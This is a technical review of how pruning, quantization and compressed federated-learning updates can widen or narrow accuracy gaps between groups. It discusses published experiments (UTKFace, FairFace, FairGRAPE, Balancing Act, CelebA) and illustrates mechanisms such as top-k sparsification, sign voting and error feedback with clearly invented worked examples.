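The bound helps explain why 8-bit models mostly kept their gaps between groups while 4-bit models were less predictable. Its derivation uses only the size of the weight change, so it applies to quantization too. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the rounding steps 17 times as large, which raises the gradient term about 17-fold and the curvature term nearly 300-fold.

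### Pruning on UTKFace

Tran and colleagues tested their account on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict ethnicity, pruned its smallest weights, and averaged the results over 10 runs. White people made up 42% of the examples and "Others" 7%. Accuracy for white faces held steady as pruning increased, then rose at the heaviest levels. Accuracy for "Others" started much lower and dropped sharply. This group also had a larger gradient and greater curvature before pruning, as the theory predicts.

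Another experiment repeated the photographs of one sex up to 20 times in the training data. The gradient for men was initially larger than the gradient for women, but it became the smaller of the two once there were enough photographs of men. This is good evidence that group size affects gradients, but it does not show how pruning would then have affected each group.

In nearly all of these experiments, the groups were also the labels, which complicates the interpretation. A pruned network that predicts "White" more often will get more white faces right and more of the others wrong, even if it has not become worse at telling faces apart. This is a realistic possibility, because Iofinova and colleagues found that heavily pruned networks predict the rarer value of an attribute too seldom.

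In one test, Tran and colleagues had a small network predict ethnicity and compared its accuracy across age groups, so the groups differed from the labels. They also tried a remedy that pushes every group's loss towards the overall loss. The gap in this table is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst age groups, in percentage points.

| Weights pruned | Accuracy, ordinary pruning | Gap, ordinary pruning | Accuracy, losses equalized after pruning | Gap, losses equalized after pruning |
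|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6% | 17.9 | 53.8% | 17.2 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 18.6 | 53.2% | 16.1 |
| 70% | 52.9% | 15.2 | 49.7% | 16.3 |
| 90% | 55.9% | 13.4 | 47.2% | 5.0 |

With ordinary pruning, the gap was smaller at 90% than at 30%. The theory would lead one to expect the opposite, though it does not rule this result out, since heavier pruning raises the upper bound on the harm and not necessarily the harm itself. At 90% pruning, the remedy cut the gap to 5 points but lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. In larger networks, Tran and colleagues found that equalizing losses narrowed gaps with little or no drop in accuracy.

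### Room for rare examples

A network can learn common examples from the patterns they share, but it has to memorize an unusual example that resembles nothing else in the training set. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines a learning algorithm as memorizing an example's label if the trained model gets that example right but would probably have got it wrong had the example been left out. Memorizing helps with new data when rare types are collectively common, because a new example may resemble a memorized one. A smaller network has less room to store such cases.

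Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found direct evidence that memorizing training images improves accuracy. They trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared networks that had seen a given image with those that had not, and found 1,015 pairs of training and test images in which memorizing the training image made a network much more likely to classify the test image correctly. They then retrained without the training images in those pairs, which made up at most about 2% of the training set. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

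Feldman and Zhang infer that compression is likely to limit memorization and so hurt under-represented subpopulations more, but they did not compress any models. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) comes a little closer to testing this by comparing a linear classifier, which cannot memorize unusual examples, with a network of 66 million weights. Removing the most memorized training examples narrowed the gap between the two only slightly, so memorization may explain just a small part of the network's advantage.

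The most extensive test with pruning is by Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. They tested four pruning rules, one of which removed weights at random, on two network architectures, using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In the X-ray training set, the most common label had 44,625 images and the rarest had 88. Under all four rules, performance on rarer conditions generally fell earlier and by a larger proportion. They suggest that a network learns common conditions through many overlapping pathways and can lose some of them, whereas a rare condition depends on only a few.

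Part of this pattern may come from the measure. Khalid and colleagues used average precision, which is higher when a model ranks images with a condition above those without it. A random ranking scores roughly the share of images that have the condition. For "no finding", the most common label in the X-ray test set, that share is 38%, so a perfect score can fall by only 62% before reaching the random level. For the rarest label, with 55 of 21,081 test images, it can fall by more than 99%. When pruning ruins a model, rare conditions will therefore show the largest relative losses whatever the cause. The results at moderate sparsity are better evidence because the models still worked.

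Pruning can widen accuracy gaps between classes even when no class is rarer than the others. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, used four image datasets with equal numbers of examples in every class. They measured the difference between each class's accuracy and the overall accuracy, as a fraction of the overall accuracy. Classes that were already below average fell further behind on this measure at high sparsity (up to 98%), while the differences tended to shrink at low sparsity.

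This too is a relative measure. In an example from the paper, accuracy on two classes falls from 90% and 70% to 70% and 50%. The gap stays at 20 points, but the measure rises by a third because overall accuracy drops from 80% to 60%. But falling accuracy cannot be the full explanation, because random pruning also lowered accuracy and did not increase the relative differences.

Good and colleagues also found that smaller networks and harder tasks generally made the effect stronger at high sparsity. This supports a role for capacity, provided that the networks lack room for difficult examples in general. Even a class with as many images as any other can contain rare types, such as an unusual breed in a class of dogs.

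### Answers that were already close

A small disturbance can reverse a prediction that was barely above the 50% cut-off but will rarely reverse one made with 99% confidence. Compression should therefore change a larger share of predictions for groups with many uncertain predictions, regardless of how common those groups are in the training data.

Tran and colleagues' analysis includes this effect. They show that for a yes-or-no classifier, the upper limit on the curvature of a group's loss depends partly on the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This quantity is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A group with many predictions near 0.5 can therefore have much higher curvature than one with confident predictions.

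In the quantized language models that Hua and colleagues tested, uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Because the changes went in both directions, uncertainty predicts whether an answer will change better than it predicts harm. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 borderline yes-or-no cases right and compression reverses 100 of its answers at random, about 60 correct answers become wrong and about 40 wrong ones become correct. A tenth of the answers change, but the number of errors rises by only about 20. A large rise in a group's errors requires something that pushes its answers in one direction, such as a growing tendency to choose the more common label.

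Some groups fare better after compression. When Kolluri and colleagues removed two layers from a speech recognition model, the error rate for Native American speakers fell by 2.5 points while the rate for Black speakers rose. A shortage of capacity does not readily explain the improvement, but the retraining of another part of the model might.

The three explanations make different predictions:

| | Poor fit (gradient and curvature) | Limited capacity | Close calls |
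|---|---|---|---|
| Examples most at risk | Those in groups with steep or sharply curved loss | Those unlike most of the training data | Those with uncertain predictions |
| Wrong answers corrected by compression | Possible | Not expected | Common |
| Larger network at the same sparsity | No clear prediction | Less harm | Less harm only if predictions are more confident |
| Repeating a small group's training examples | Less harm | Little help with new examples | Helps only if new examples are also further from the boundary |

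The evidence on network size is mixed. Larger networks were less affected by pruning in Good and colleagues' experiments, but larger language models were no more stable under quantization in Hua and colleagues' experiments. The two results may be compatible, because pruning removes weights and quantization keeps them all. Rare attributes were over-represented among compression identified exemplars (CIEs), as limited capacity would predict. But many CIEs are also borderline cases, so they provide little evidence for choosing between the explanations.

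### FairGRAPE: a pruning score for each group

If ordinary pruning harms a group by removing weights that matter mainly to that group, keeping those weights should help. *FairGRAPE* (Lin, Kim and Joo, 2022) describes a method that does this. For each weight w and group k, it calculates an importance score, (w × g)², where g is the slope of group k's loss with respect to w. This score estimates the square of the change in the group's loss if the weight were removed. The method then selects the weights to keep one at a time. It finds the group whose share of the total importance has dropped furthest below its original value, and keeps the weight most important to that group. It prunes in many small rounds and retrains the model between them.

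One experiment used a ResNet-34 on FairFace, a face dataset with a fairly even racial balance. This table shows the accuracy of race prediction at 99% sparsity.

| Group | Images in dataset | Unpruned | Smallest weights removed | FairGRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,612 | 73.9% | 64.7% | 72.2% |
| Hispanic | 14,990 | 59.6% | 8.6% | 47.5% |
| East Asian | 13,837 | 77.6% | 78.3% | 75.8% |
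| Indian | 13,835 | 75.4% | 37.8% | 70.2% |
| Black | 13,789 | 83.2% | 77.9% | 80.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 12,210 | 66.9% | 31.1% | 56.3% |
| Middle Eastern | 10,425 | 66.2% | 30.0% | 48.6% |

Ordinary pruning reduced accuracy most for Hispanic faces, although they were the second-largest group. East Asian and Indian faces had almost the same number of images and similar accuracy before pruning, yet one group gained 0.7 points and the other lost 37.6. Neither group size nor initial accuracy can explain that difference. Race was also the label the network was predicting, so after pruning it may have started predicting some races far more often than others.

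FairGRAPE reduced the standard deviation of accuracy losses across races from 19.9 points to 6.1. With SNIP, which scores weights similarly but without regard to groups, it was 10.7. This suggests that scoring weights by group helps, but the two methods also differ in their retraining.

Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of group scores on CelebA, where the labels were facial attributes and the groups were men and women. The full method had a spread of 0.11 points, compared with 0.31 without group scores and 0.34 without gradual retraining. However, the accuracies reported for the version without group scores exactly match those of another method in the paper, which ranks weights by size. That version therefore seems to differ from the full method in its basic scoring rule as well.

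Two further experiments cast doubt on the idea that pruning rules simply fail to account for minority groups. When Lin and colleagues calculated SNIP's scores from non-white faces only, the spread of losses in a gender classifier rose from 1.62 to 1.90 points, and the same change to another method, GraSP, raised it from 1.77 to 2.31. When they used seven clusters of similar-looking images instead of race labels in FairGRAPE, the spread on FairFace was 7.4 points, not much worse than the 6.1 with the labels. Much of FairGRAPE's benefit may come from preserving a variety of visual features, whether or not they correspond to race.

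More recent methods also change what compression is designed to preserve. *FairLRF* (2025) adapts low-rank factorization to reduce bias, and Proskurina and colleagues suggest that their paired-sentence objective for pruning could be extended to quantization and distillation. If such methods succeed, that would show that the harm is avoidable, but not which explanation is right, because preserving a group's outputs could help under any of them.

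### Balancing Act: limits on each group's accuracy loss

In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) point out that equalizing losses, as Tran and colleagues did, ignores how well the original model performed on each group. They instead limit how far any group's drop in accuracy may exceed the overall drop. If overall accuracy falls by 2 points and the limit is 1 point, no group may lose more than 3 points. During retraining, a group that exceeds the limit gets more influence on the weights until its drop is back within the limit. A single batch may contain very few members of a small group, so the method estimates each group's accuracy from its most recent examples across several batches.

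The table shows the worst group's excess loss, in percentage points, on the training data and then on the test data. The groups are combinations of race and sex in the first two rows and the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 row.

| Dataset and sparsity | Ordinary retraining | Equal losses | Limits on accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 90% | 10.0 / 3.1 | 2.4 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 2.3 |
| UTKFace, 92.5% | 30.7 / 3.6 | 8.6 / 3.3 | 2.3 / 3.3 |
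| FairFace, 99% | 2.3 / 2.1 | 2.6 / 2.4 | 1.8 / 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 92.5% | 3.0 / 14.3 | 5.7 / 13.3 | 1.6 / 13.8 |

The limits worked very well on the training data. On UTKFace at 92.5% sparsity, they reduced the worst excess loss from 30.7 points to 2.3. On the test data, they reduced it from 3.6 points to 3.3, a difference well within the variation between runs, and the gap between the most and least affected groups rose from 8.8 points to 10.8. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that every method they considered, including their own, failed to correct the disparities on unseen data.

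The uncompressed network had probably memorized most of its training faces, and the pruned one lacked the capacity to do so for some smaller groups. That would produce a large loss on the training data. But if memorizing those faces had helped little with new ones, forgetting them would do little harm on the test data, which is consistent with the 3.6 points. Feldman and Zhang's results show that memorization can matter for new examples, so the effect on test data probably depends on how closely the new examples resemble the memorized ones.

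Results from earlier in retraining are consistent with this explanation. On UTKFace at 90% sparsity, Hashemizadeh and colleagues also tested the version of the ordinary model that had the highest test accuracy during retraining. Its worst excess loss on the training data was 44.8 points, compared with 10.0 at the end of retraining. The network apparently learned many of the small groups' training faces late. Stopping when average accuracy peaks may therefore leave some groups worse off, although the difference on the test data was smaller and much less certain (6.9 points against 3.1).

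Ordinary retraining also did surprisingly well against FairGRAPE. On FairFace at 99% sparsity, both reached about 65% test accuracy, but the worst excess loss was 2.1 points with ordinary retraining and 10.7 with FairGRAPE. Lin and colleagues' ordinary pruning had reached only 47.9% accuracy with the same architecture, dataset and sparsity. Hashemizadeh and colleagues started from a published FairFace model, pruned it gradually over 15 passes through the data, left the first and last layers intact and then kept training. They took the FairGRAPE figures from the original paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. Even so, careful pruning without group information seems to have protected the worst-affected group better than FairGRAPE, which was designed to do so.

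## How compressing an update differs from compressing a finished model

Compressing a finished model changes its weights directly, and the damage is permanent unless an engineer retrains the model. Compressing an update only changes how far each weight moves in one round of training. For example, pruning a weight of 0.50 sets it to zero, whereas a weight of 0.50 that a client leaves out of its update stays at 0.50 and can still move in the next round.

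### Compression inside a federated round

With compression, client i sends C(uᵢ), a shortened version of its update uᵢ. If all n clients have the same number of examples, the server changes the shared weights from w to

w + (1/n) Σᵢ C(uᵢ).

Most of this research focuses on the upload because home connections usually send data more slowly than they receive it. Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Federated Learning: Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency*, give US averages of 55.0 megabits per second for downloads and 18.9 for uploads.

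Stochastic rounding keeps every entry of the update but rounds it up or down at random. In the one-bit version that Konečný and colleagues describe, each entry becomes either the largest or the smallest value in the update, and an entry closer to the largest is more likely to become the largest. The probabilities make the rounded value equal the original on average. *Better Methods and Theory for Federated Learning* (Horváth, 2022) gives an example with levels at powers of two, where 2.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.75 and 4 with probability 0.25. The average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5, whereas rounding to the nearest level would always give 2.

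Random sparsification sends k of the update's d entries, chosen at random, and multiplies them by d/k to make up for the missing ones. Top-k sparsification sends the k entries with the largest absolute values, unchanged. Sign-only compression sends one bit per entry, giving its sign. The server can then move each weight by a fixed step in the direction sent by the majority of clients.

The table applies these methods to an invented update, (0.80, −0.30, 0.10, 0.05).

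| Method | One possible result | Average over many tries |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic rounding, 1 bit | (0.80, −0.30, −0.30, 0.80) | (0.80, −0.30, 0.10, 0.05) |
| Random sparsification, 2 entries | (0, −0.60, 0, 0.10) | (0.80, −0.30, 0.10, 0.05) |
| Top-k, 2 entries | (0.80, −0.30, 0, 0) | (0.80, −0.30, 0, 0) |
| Sign-only | (+, −, +, +) | (+, −, +, +) |

In their low-rank method, Konečný and colleagues write the update to a whole table of weights as the product of two thin tables, A and B. A is random, and the server can regenerate it from a short seed, so the client trains and sends only B. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 10, B has 10,000 entries, while the full update has a million. Other low-rank methods calculate the full update first and then approximate it.

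Konečný and colleagues combined these methods on a small image task. They kept 6.25% of the entries and stored each in 2 bits, which made the compressed layers' updates 256 times smaller and slowed training only slightly. However, they had divided the images among clients at random, so no client had unusual data.

### What "biased" means here

A compressor is unbiased if its output equals its input on average, and biased otherwise. This is a statistical property and has nothing to do with fairness to people. Either kind of compressor could widen or narrow the gap in errors between two groups.

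An unbiased compressor satisfies two conditions, where E means the average over the compressor's random choices and ‖u‖ is the length of the update:

E[C(u)] = u and E‖C(u) − u‖² ≤ ω‖u‖².

ω is an upper limit on the random error, or variance. *Uncertainty Principle for Communication Compression in Distributed and Federated Learning* (Safaryan, Shulgin and Richtárik, 2021) gives ω = d/k − 1 for random sparsification, which keeps k of an update's d entries. Keeping 1% of the entries makes ω = 99, so one client's compressed update can be very far from the true one.

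Top-k satisfies a different condition:

‖C(u) − u‖² ≤ (1 − k/d)‖u‖².

Keeping only the largest 1% of an update's entries loses at most 99% of its squared length. The loss is that large only if all the entries are the same size, and usually a few are much larger than the rest. In *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning*, Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues (2020) calculated that the five largest of 10,000 normally distributed entries hold about 14 times as much of the squared length as five random ones. For gradients from simple real models, the largest entries held three to five times as much as random ones.

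This is why engineers often prefer top-k even though its theory is weaker. Descours, Deroose and Ramon (2025) note in *Gradient Projection onto Historical Descent Directions for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* that biased compressors often do better in practice but, used alone, have no general guarantee of settling at a good solution.

### Random errors cancel and systematic ones do not

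If clients make their random choices independently, their errors partly cancel when the server averages them. The expected squared error of the average is at most

(ω/n) × (average of ‖uᵢ‖²).

With ω = 99, averaging over 1,000 clients reduces the factor from 99 to about 0.1. Averaging does not help in the same way when every client makes the same kind of error.

Beznosikov and colleagues give an example in which compressing updates moves the model away from the solution. Three clients train three weights, all equal to some positive number t. The clients' gradients, which point in the direction that increases each client's loss, are (t/2)(−11, 9, 9), (t/2)(9, −11, 9) and (t/2)(9, 9, −11). Their average is positive for every weight, so training should shrink all three weights towards the solution at zero. But each gradient's largest entry in magnitude is its −11. If clients send only that entry,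 the server increases every weight in every round. With a step size of 0.1, each weight grows to 5.4 times its starting value in ten rounds, whereas without compression it would shrink to 0.29 times that value.

Cancellation also works less well for rare patterns. Suppose that m clients have an entry of the same size for some weight and the other clients have zero. Under random sparsification, the typical error in the average for that weight, relative to its true value, is

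√((d/k − 1)/m).

In the formula, m is the number of clients with something to contribute, not the total number of clients. If 1% of entries are kept and all 1,000 clients contribute, the relative error in a single round is 31%. If only 20 contribute, it is 222%. Over 100 rounds with similar updates, these figures fall to 3% and 22%. With unbiased compression, the signal for a rare pattern is therefore correct on average but much noisier than the signal for a common one.

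Sign-only updates have a systematic error of their own. *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proved that a majority vote on signs follows the median client, while ordinary training follows the mean. In its example, the best values of a single weight for three clients are 1, 2 and 10. The mean, 4.33, minimizes the average squared error, but voting stops near 2 because any further increase loses by two votes to one. The result would be the same if the third client's best value were 1,000.

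Adding more clients does not solve this problem. The proof in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) shows that the chance of a wrong vote falls as the number of clients grows, but as Chen and colleagues point out, it assumes that clients have similar data. If a minority of clients have gradients that would move a weight the other way, adding more clients in the same proportions only makes that minority more certain to be outvoted. Chen and colleagues propose adding random noise to each client's gradient before taking its sign, which brings the expected median closer to the mean but makes each round less precise.

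### Error feedback and where to keep the memory

Error feedback stores what compression dropped and adds it to the next update. Write eₜ for the stored error at round t, starting from zero. The client sends

C(uₜ + eₜ)

and then stores

eₜ₊₁ = uₜ + eₜ − C(uₜ + eₜ).

The method works because the total sent over a whole run equals the sum of all the updates minus whatever is still in storage at the end, as adding up these equations shows. An entry too small to send grows in storage until it is among the largest and is sent. According to *A Better Alternative to Error Feedback for Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning* (2020), error feedback stops the runaway growth in the three-client example, although adding it to an unbiased compressor can make training worse.

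Small entries can be held back for many steps before they are sent. In *Deep Gradient Compression*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2017) sent only 0.1% of entries at a time, so most weights changed just once every 600 to 1,000 steps. By the time a stored entry was sent, the model had changed and the entry was out of date. With several corrections for this, a network trained on four processors reached 93.87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, compared with 93.75% without compression and 92.75% with an earlier compression method that lacked the corrections. At the same sparsity, a federated run of 500 rounds could end before some weights had changed at all.

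Differences between clients add to the delay. Redie, Arablouei and Werner (2026) explain in *SA-PEF* that when clients' data differ greatly, the stored errors can line up with each client's peculiarities and slow early training. In their method, each client starts local training from a model already shifted by part of its stored error.

The bigger obstacle for phones is that a client can send what it stored only if it takes part again. Avent and colleagues describe phones in large federations as "stateless" because each is likely to participate only once in training a given model. Suppose a server randomly selects 1,000 of 10 million phones in each of 1,000 rounds. About 95% of the phones that take part will do so only once, so they will never send what they stored. For them, top-k with error feedback is the same as top-k without it. By contrast, a federation of hospitals might have 2 to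 100 clients that can join every round and keep their stored errors throughout.

One alternative is to keep the memory on the server, so that clients don't have to store anything between rounds. In *FetchSGD* (2020), each client compresses its gradient into a sketch, a small random summary from which the server can approximately recover the largest entries. Adding the clients' sketches gives the sketch of their summed gradients, so the server can combine them, extract the largest entries of the combined gradient and store the rest for the next round.

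*Communication Compression for Distributed Learning with Aggregate and Server-Guided Feedback* (Ortega, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another method, CAFe, which needs no stored errors. The server sends every client the previous round's average update, and each client compresses only the difference between its own update and that average. This works well for clients whose updates are close to the average, who will tend to be in the majority.

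The guarantee that Ortega and colleagues prove for CAFe, like the one for plain top-k, depends on how similar the clients are. Let B² be a number such that the average squared length of the clients' gradients is never more than B² times the squared length of their average. For top-k, the condition is

(1 − k/d) B² < 1.

If clients send 1% of their entries, the theoretical guarantee holds only when B² is below about 1.01, which requires the clients' gradients to be almost identical. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover clients whose gradients differ substantially, which is the case that matters for minority groups. Training may still succeed in that case.

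### Ten clients and two weights

An invented example shows how these methods can treat a majority and a minority. Nine majority clients each have the update (1.0, 0.1), and one minority client has (0.2, 0.8). The average is (0.92, 0.17). The updates stay the same in every round, which is unrealistic but makes the effects easy to follow.

If each client sends only its largest entry, the average becomes (0.90, 0.08). The 0.08 is the minority client's full contribution to the second entry, and what disappears is the small amount that the nine majority clients would have added. If the server instead averages the full updates and keeps only the largest entry of the average, the result is (0.92, 0). This removes the change that the minority client most needs. (In this simple form, the clients still upload everything. FetchSGD's sketches are a way to get a similar result with smaller uploads.)

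We can measure the harm by multiplying the combined update by a client's own update, entry by entry, and adding the results. If the steps are small and each client's update points down the slope of its own loss, this sum approximates how much the round helps that client. The same slope effect appears in Tran and colleagues' bound on a group's added loss. For the minority client without compression, the sum is 0.92 × 0.2 + 0.17 × 0.8 = 0.320.

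| Method | Combined update | Progress, majority client | Progress, minority client |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | (0.92, 0.17) | 0.937 | 0.320 |
| Each client's largest entry | (0.90, 0.08) | 0.908 (−3%) | 0.244 (−24%) |
| Largest entry of the average | (0.92, 0) | 0.920 (−2%) | 0.184 (−43%) |
| CAFe with one entry, from round 4 | (0.92, 0.105) | 0.931 (−1%) | 0.268 (−16%) |
| One random entry, doubled (on average) | (0.92, 0.17) | 0.937 | 0.320 |

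Keeping only the largest entry of the averaged update reduces the minority client's progress by 43% but reduces average progress across all ten clients by only 3%, so an engineer who tracked only average progress would hardly notice the minority client's loss.

Error feedback on the server removes the loss after a delay. The dropped second entry grows by 0.17 each round and reaches 1.02 in round six. It is then larger than the first entry's 0.92, so the server applies it. The cycle repeats every six rounds, and the long-run average is the correct (0.92, 0.17). If the clients store the dropped entries instead, each majority client's second entry grows by 0.1 per round and does not exceed its first entry until round 11, so a majority phone that takes part only once would never send its second entry.

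CAFe does less well here than its design might suggest. It gets the first entry exactly right by round four, but the second stays at 0.105. By then the minority client differs from the average by −0.72 in the first entry and +0.69 in the second. It can send only one entry, so it always sends the first, where the difference is larger. Real updates change from round to round, which could lead the client to send the second entry in some rounds.

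With random selection, each client sends one of its two entries, doubled so that the average over many rounds is correct. A single round typically deviates by 0.30 in the first entry, a third of its true value, and by 0.085 in the second, half of its true value. In half of the rounds, the server does not receive the minority client's change to the second weight.

A sign vote would help the minority client. All ten clients' updates increase both weights, so the vote increases both by the same amount. A step of size 1 gives each majority client 1.1 units of progress and the minority client 1.0. Without compression, the ratio is almost three to one. But if the majority's second entry were −0.05 instead of 0.1, the vote would hurt the minority client. Nine of the ten clients would vote to decrease the second weight, even though the true average would still be positive, at 0.035.

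The example has only two weights, and its numbers were chosen so that the change the minority needs is small in the average. In a real network, the largest 1% of entries might include most of the changes a minority group needs. Experiments would have to measure how often that happens.

### Full capacity and later corrections

The limited-capacity explanation does not directly apply to compressed updates. A shared model trained with them keeps all its weights at full precision, so it has as much capacity to fit unusual examples as a model trained without compression, although it may end up using that capacity less effectively.

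Low-rank updates could be an exception if every client used the same random table A in every round. Training could then change the weights only in a small set of directions, so the model would in effect have fewer adjustable weights. Konečný and colleagues avoid this by generating a new A for each client in each round. With 50 clients and updates of rank 10, the average update from a single round can have a rank of 500.

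The explanation based on close calls still applies to compressed updates, because compressing them will generally lead to somewhat different final weights. A different random order of clients will generally change the weights too, so a few flipped predictions are not evidence that compression caused harm.

Later rounds can also correct earlier errors, because clients calculate each new update from the current model. If the server drops a change that a group needs, the next updates from the group's clients will include it again. In the ten-client example, suppose the first entry of the average halves each round as the model improves, while the second stays at 0.17. By round four the first entry has fallen to 0.115 and the second is the largest, so the server applies the second even without error feedback. This correction is less certain if the large entries never shrink. Clients with different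 data can keep sending large, opposing updates even when the average update is zero, and compression may keep dropping their small entries.

Later training may not be able to correct some early errors. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes networks that were first trained on blurred images, as if they had cataracts. If the blurring lasted too long, the networks ended up less accurate, even after training on clear images.

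Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Accordion*, found something similar for compression. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 with low-rank updates and identified two critical periods: the first 20 passes through the data, and the 10 passes after pass 150, when the learning rate dropped. Compressing mildly during those periods and heavily the rest of the time gave the same accuracy as compressing mildly throughout. When they compressed heavily during the critical periods and not at all elsewhere, the model never recovered the lost accuracy.

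This experiment shows that later training does not always correct earlier compression errors, but it used four machines in a cluster, not a federation of clients with different data. It measured only overall accuracy, so it is unknown whether the lost accuracy fell mostly on rare examples. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that the timing of critical periods is hard to predict. In a federation, a small group's critical period could come later than everyone else's if the model learns the group's patterns late.

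### Three predictions for groups

These mechanisms lead to three competing predictions about the gap in error rates between groups. They are reasoning, not findings.

| Prediction | Conditions that favour it | What the gap would do |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect | Mild or unbiased compression, or error feedback that works; many clients from every group; long training | End up the same as without compression |
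| Slower learning of rare patterns | Top-k or very noisy updates; rare patterns with small entries; later rounds that can still correct errors | Be wider at first, then close with more rounds |
| Lasting harm | Heavy compression in a critical period; sign votes that a minority always loses; dropped entries that no one stores | Stay wider even after further training without compression |

The second prediction can turn into the third. Engineers stop training after a fixed number of rounds or when average accuracy levels off. If the model has learned the majority's patterns by then but is still learning the minority's, the delay becomes a permanent gap in the deployed model. A learning rate that falls during training has a similar effect, because late changes move the weights less.

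The type of federation also affects which prediction is most plausible. If a few hospitals all join every round, they can use error feedback, which makes lasting harm from dropped entries less likely. Changes from a hospital with unusual patients could still be delayed. Top-k is riskier for millions of phones that each take part once, because nothing stores the entries they drop. Unbiased compression suits them better if enough phones from the smaller group take part for the noise to average out.

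## What experiments on compressed federated updates have measured

Caldas, Konečný and colleagues (2018) raised the question of how compression might affect fairness in federated learning two years before Hooker and colleagues published their CelebA results. In *Expanding the Reach of Federated Learning by Reducing Client Resource Requirements*, they were concerned that slow connections would keep some people out of training, and suggested studying whether heavier compression for some users could "prevent unfairly biased models". Their experiments measured only overall accuracy.

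They saw compression as a possible remedy. It could narrow a gap compared with leaving out people who have slow connections, but widen it compared with giving them better ones. Suppose that one group's phones have slow connections and can send only a sixteenth of each update's entries, chosen at random, while everyone else's phones send half. If only 100 clients in a round would change a particular weight, the earlier formula for random sparsification gives a typical error in that change of 39% if those clients have slow connections and 10% if they have fast ones. The error is about four times as large for the slow group, but if their phones can take part only with heavy compression, the server would otherwise receive nothing from them.

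After 2020, Hooker and colleagues' finding became a general warning. *Self-Distilled Quantization* (2023), a paper on compressing language models, extrapolates it in its ethics statement to quantization combined with distillation, which compresses a finished model rather than updates.

Experiments on compressed federated updates offer little direct evidence on whether compression amplifies bias. Most report a single accuracy figure for the final model, and those that come closest to testing fairness compare clients rather than demographic groups.

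### Fairness between clients

*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fairness between clients from group fairness. Fairness between clients means that the model works about equally well for every device or institution. Group fairness concerns differences between groups of people, and one client may hold data on several groups.

A model can perform equally well for every client and still be very unfair between groups. In a hypothetical network of ten hospitals, 90% of each hospital's patients are from group A and 10% are from group B. If the model's error rate is 5% for A and 25% for B, every hospital has an error rate of 7%. If compression then raises B's error rate to 35%, every hospital's rate rises to 8%. The hospitals' rates are still equal, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 percentage points to 30.

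*Enhancing Convergence, Privacy and Fairness for Wireless Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) reports two measures of fairness between clients in a simulated wireless network. One is the highest test loss of any client. The other is Jain's fairness index,

J = (Σ xₙ)² / (N Σ xₙ²),

where xₙ is the training loss of client n and N is the number of clients. The index is 1 when all the losses are equal. Four clients with losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 have an index of 0.75. If the first three deteriorated until they matched the fourth, the index would rise to 1, although nobody would be better off. That makes the worst client's loss a necessary companion to it.

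The paper's client-scheduling method did better than the alternatives on both accuracy and worst-client loss. However, the system combined quantization with privacy noise and transmission errors, and the experiments compared different scheduling policies and different training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of quantization on the worst-served client. The data were handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs of objects and animals, so there were no demographic groups to compare.

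### CelebA with 9,343 clients

Prasad, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling Security and Communication Efficiency in Federated Learning*, came close to running a federated version of the 2020 experiment. They used the LEAF benchmark's version of CelebA, divided among 9,343 clients, and compressed the updates in several ways. Each client is one celebrity, and the task is to tell whether the person is smiling.

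They aimed to make compression work with secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not any single update. Combining the two requires all clients in a round to compress the same way. The table shows some of their CelebA results, averaged over three runs.

| Compression of updates | Reduction in upload size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.2% |
| Rounding, 9 bits sent per weight | 3.5-fold | 91.2% |
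| Random sparsification, 50% of entries dropped | 2-fold | 91.1% |
| Random sparsification, 90% dropped | 9.5-fold | 90.4% |
| Random sparsification, 99% dropped | 64-fold | 83.8% |
| Product quantization, 16 patterns of 4 weights | 26-fold | 91.2% |
| Product quantization, 8 patterns of 4 weights | 33-fold | 91.0% |
| Product quantization, 8 patterns of 18 weights | 84-fold | 89.1% |

Prasad and colleagues use "pruning" to mean random sparsification of the updates, not of the model. Product quantization divides an update into short blocks and replaces each block with the closest pattern from a shared list, called a codebook. The client sends only the number of each chosen pattern. Prasad and colleagues report roughly 30-fold compression at equal accuracy.

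The federated results could include a drop in accuracy for one group as large as the one Hooker and colleagues found, without it showing up in the average. At 33-fold compression, average accuracy was 0.2 points lower than without compression, no more than the usual variation between runs. If that whole drop fell on a group making up 15% of the test data, about the share of older men in CelebA's standard test photographs, the group's accuracy would fall by 1.3 points. In Hooker and colleagues' experiment, pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy for older men by 1.2 points.

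Prasad and colleagues' tables don't break accuracy down by sex, age or client. CelebA has labels for sex and age, so they could have calculated accuracy for those groups using only the predictions of models they had already trained. Results for single clients would be less useful. The average client has about 21 photographs, so keeping a fifth for testing would leave about four, and one more mistake would lower the client's accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

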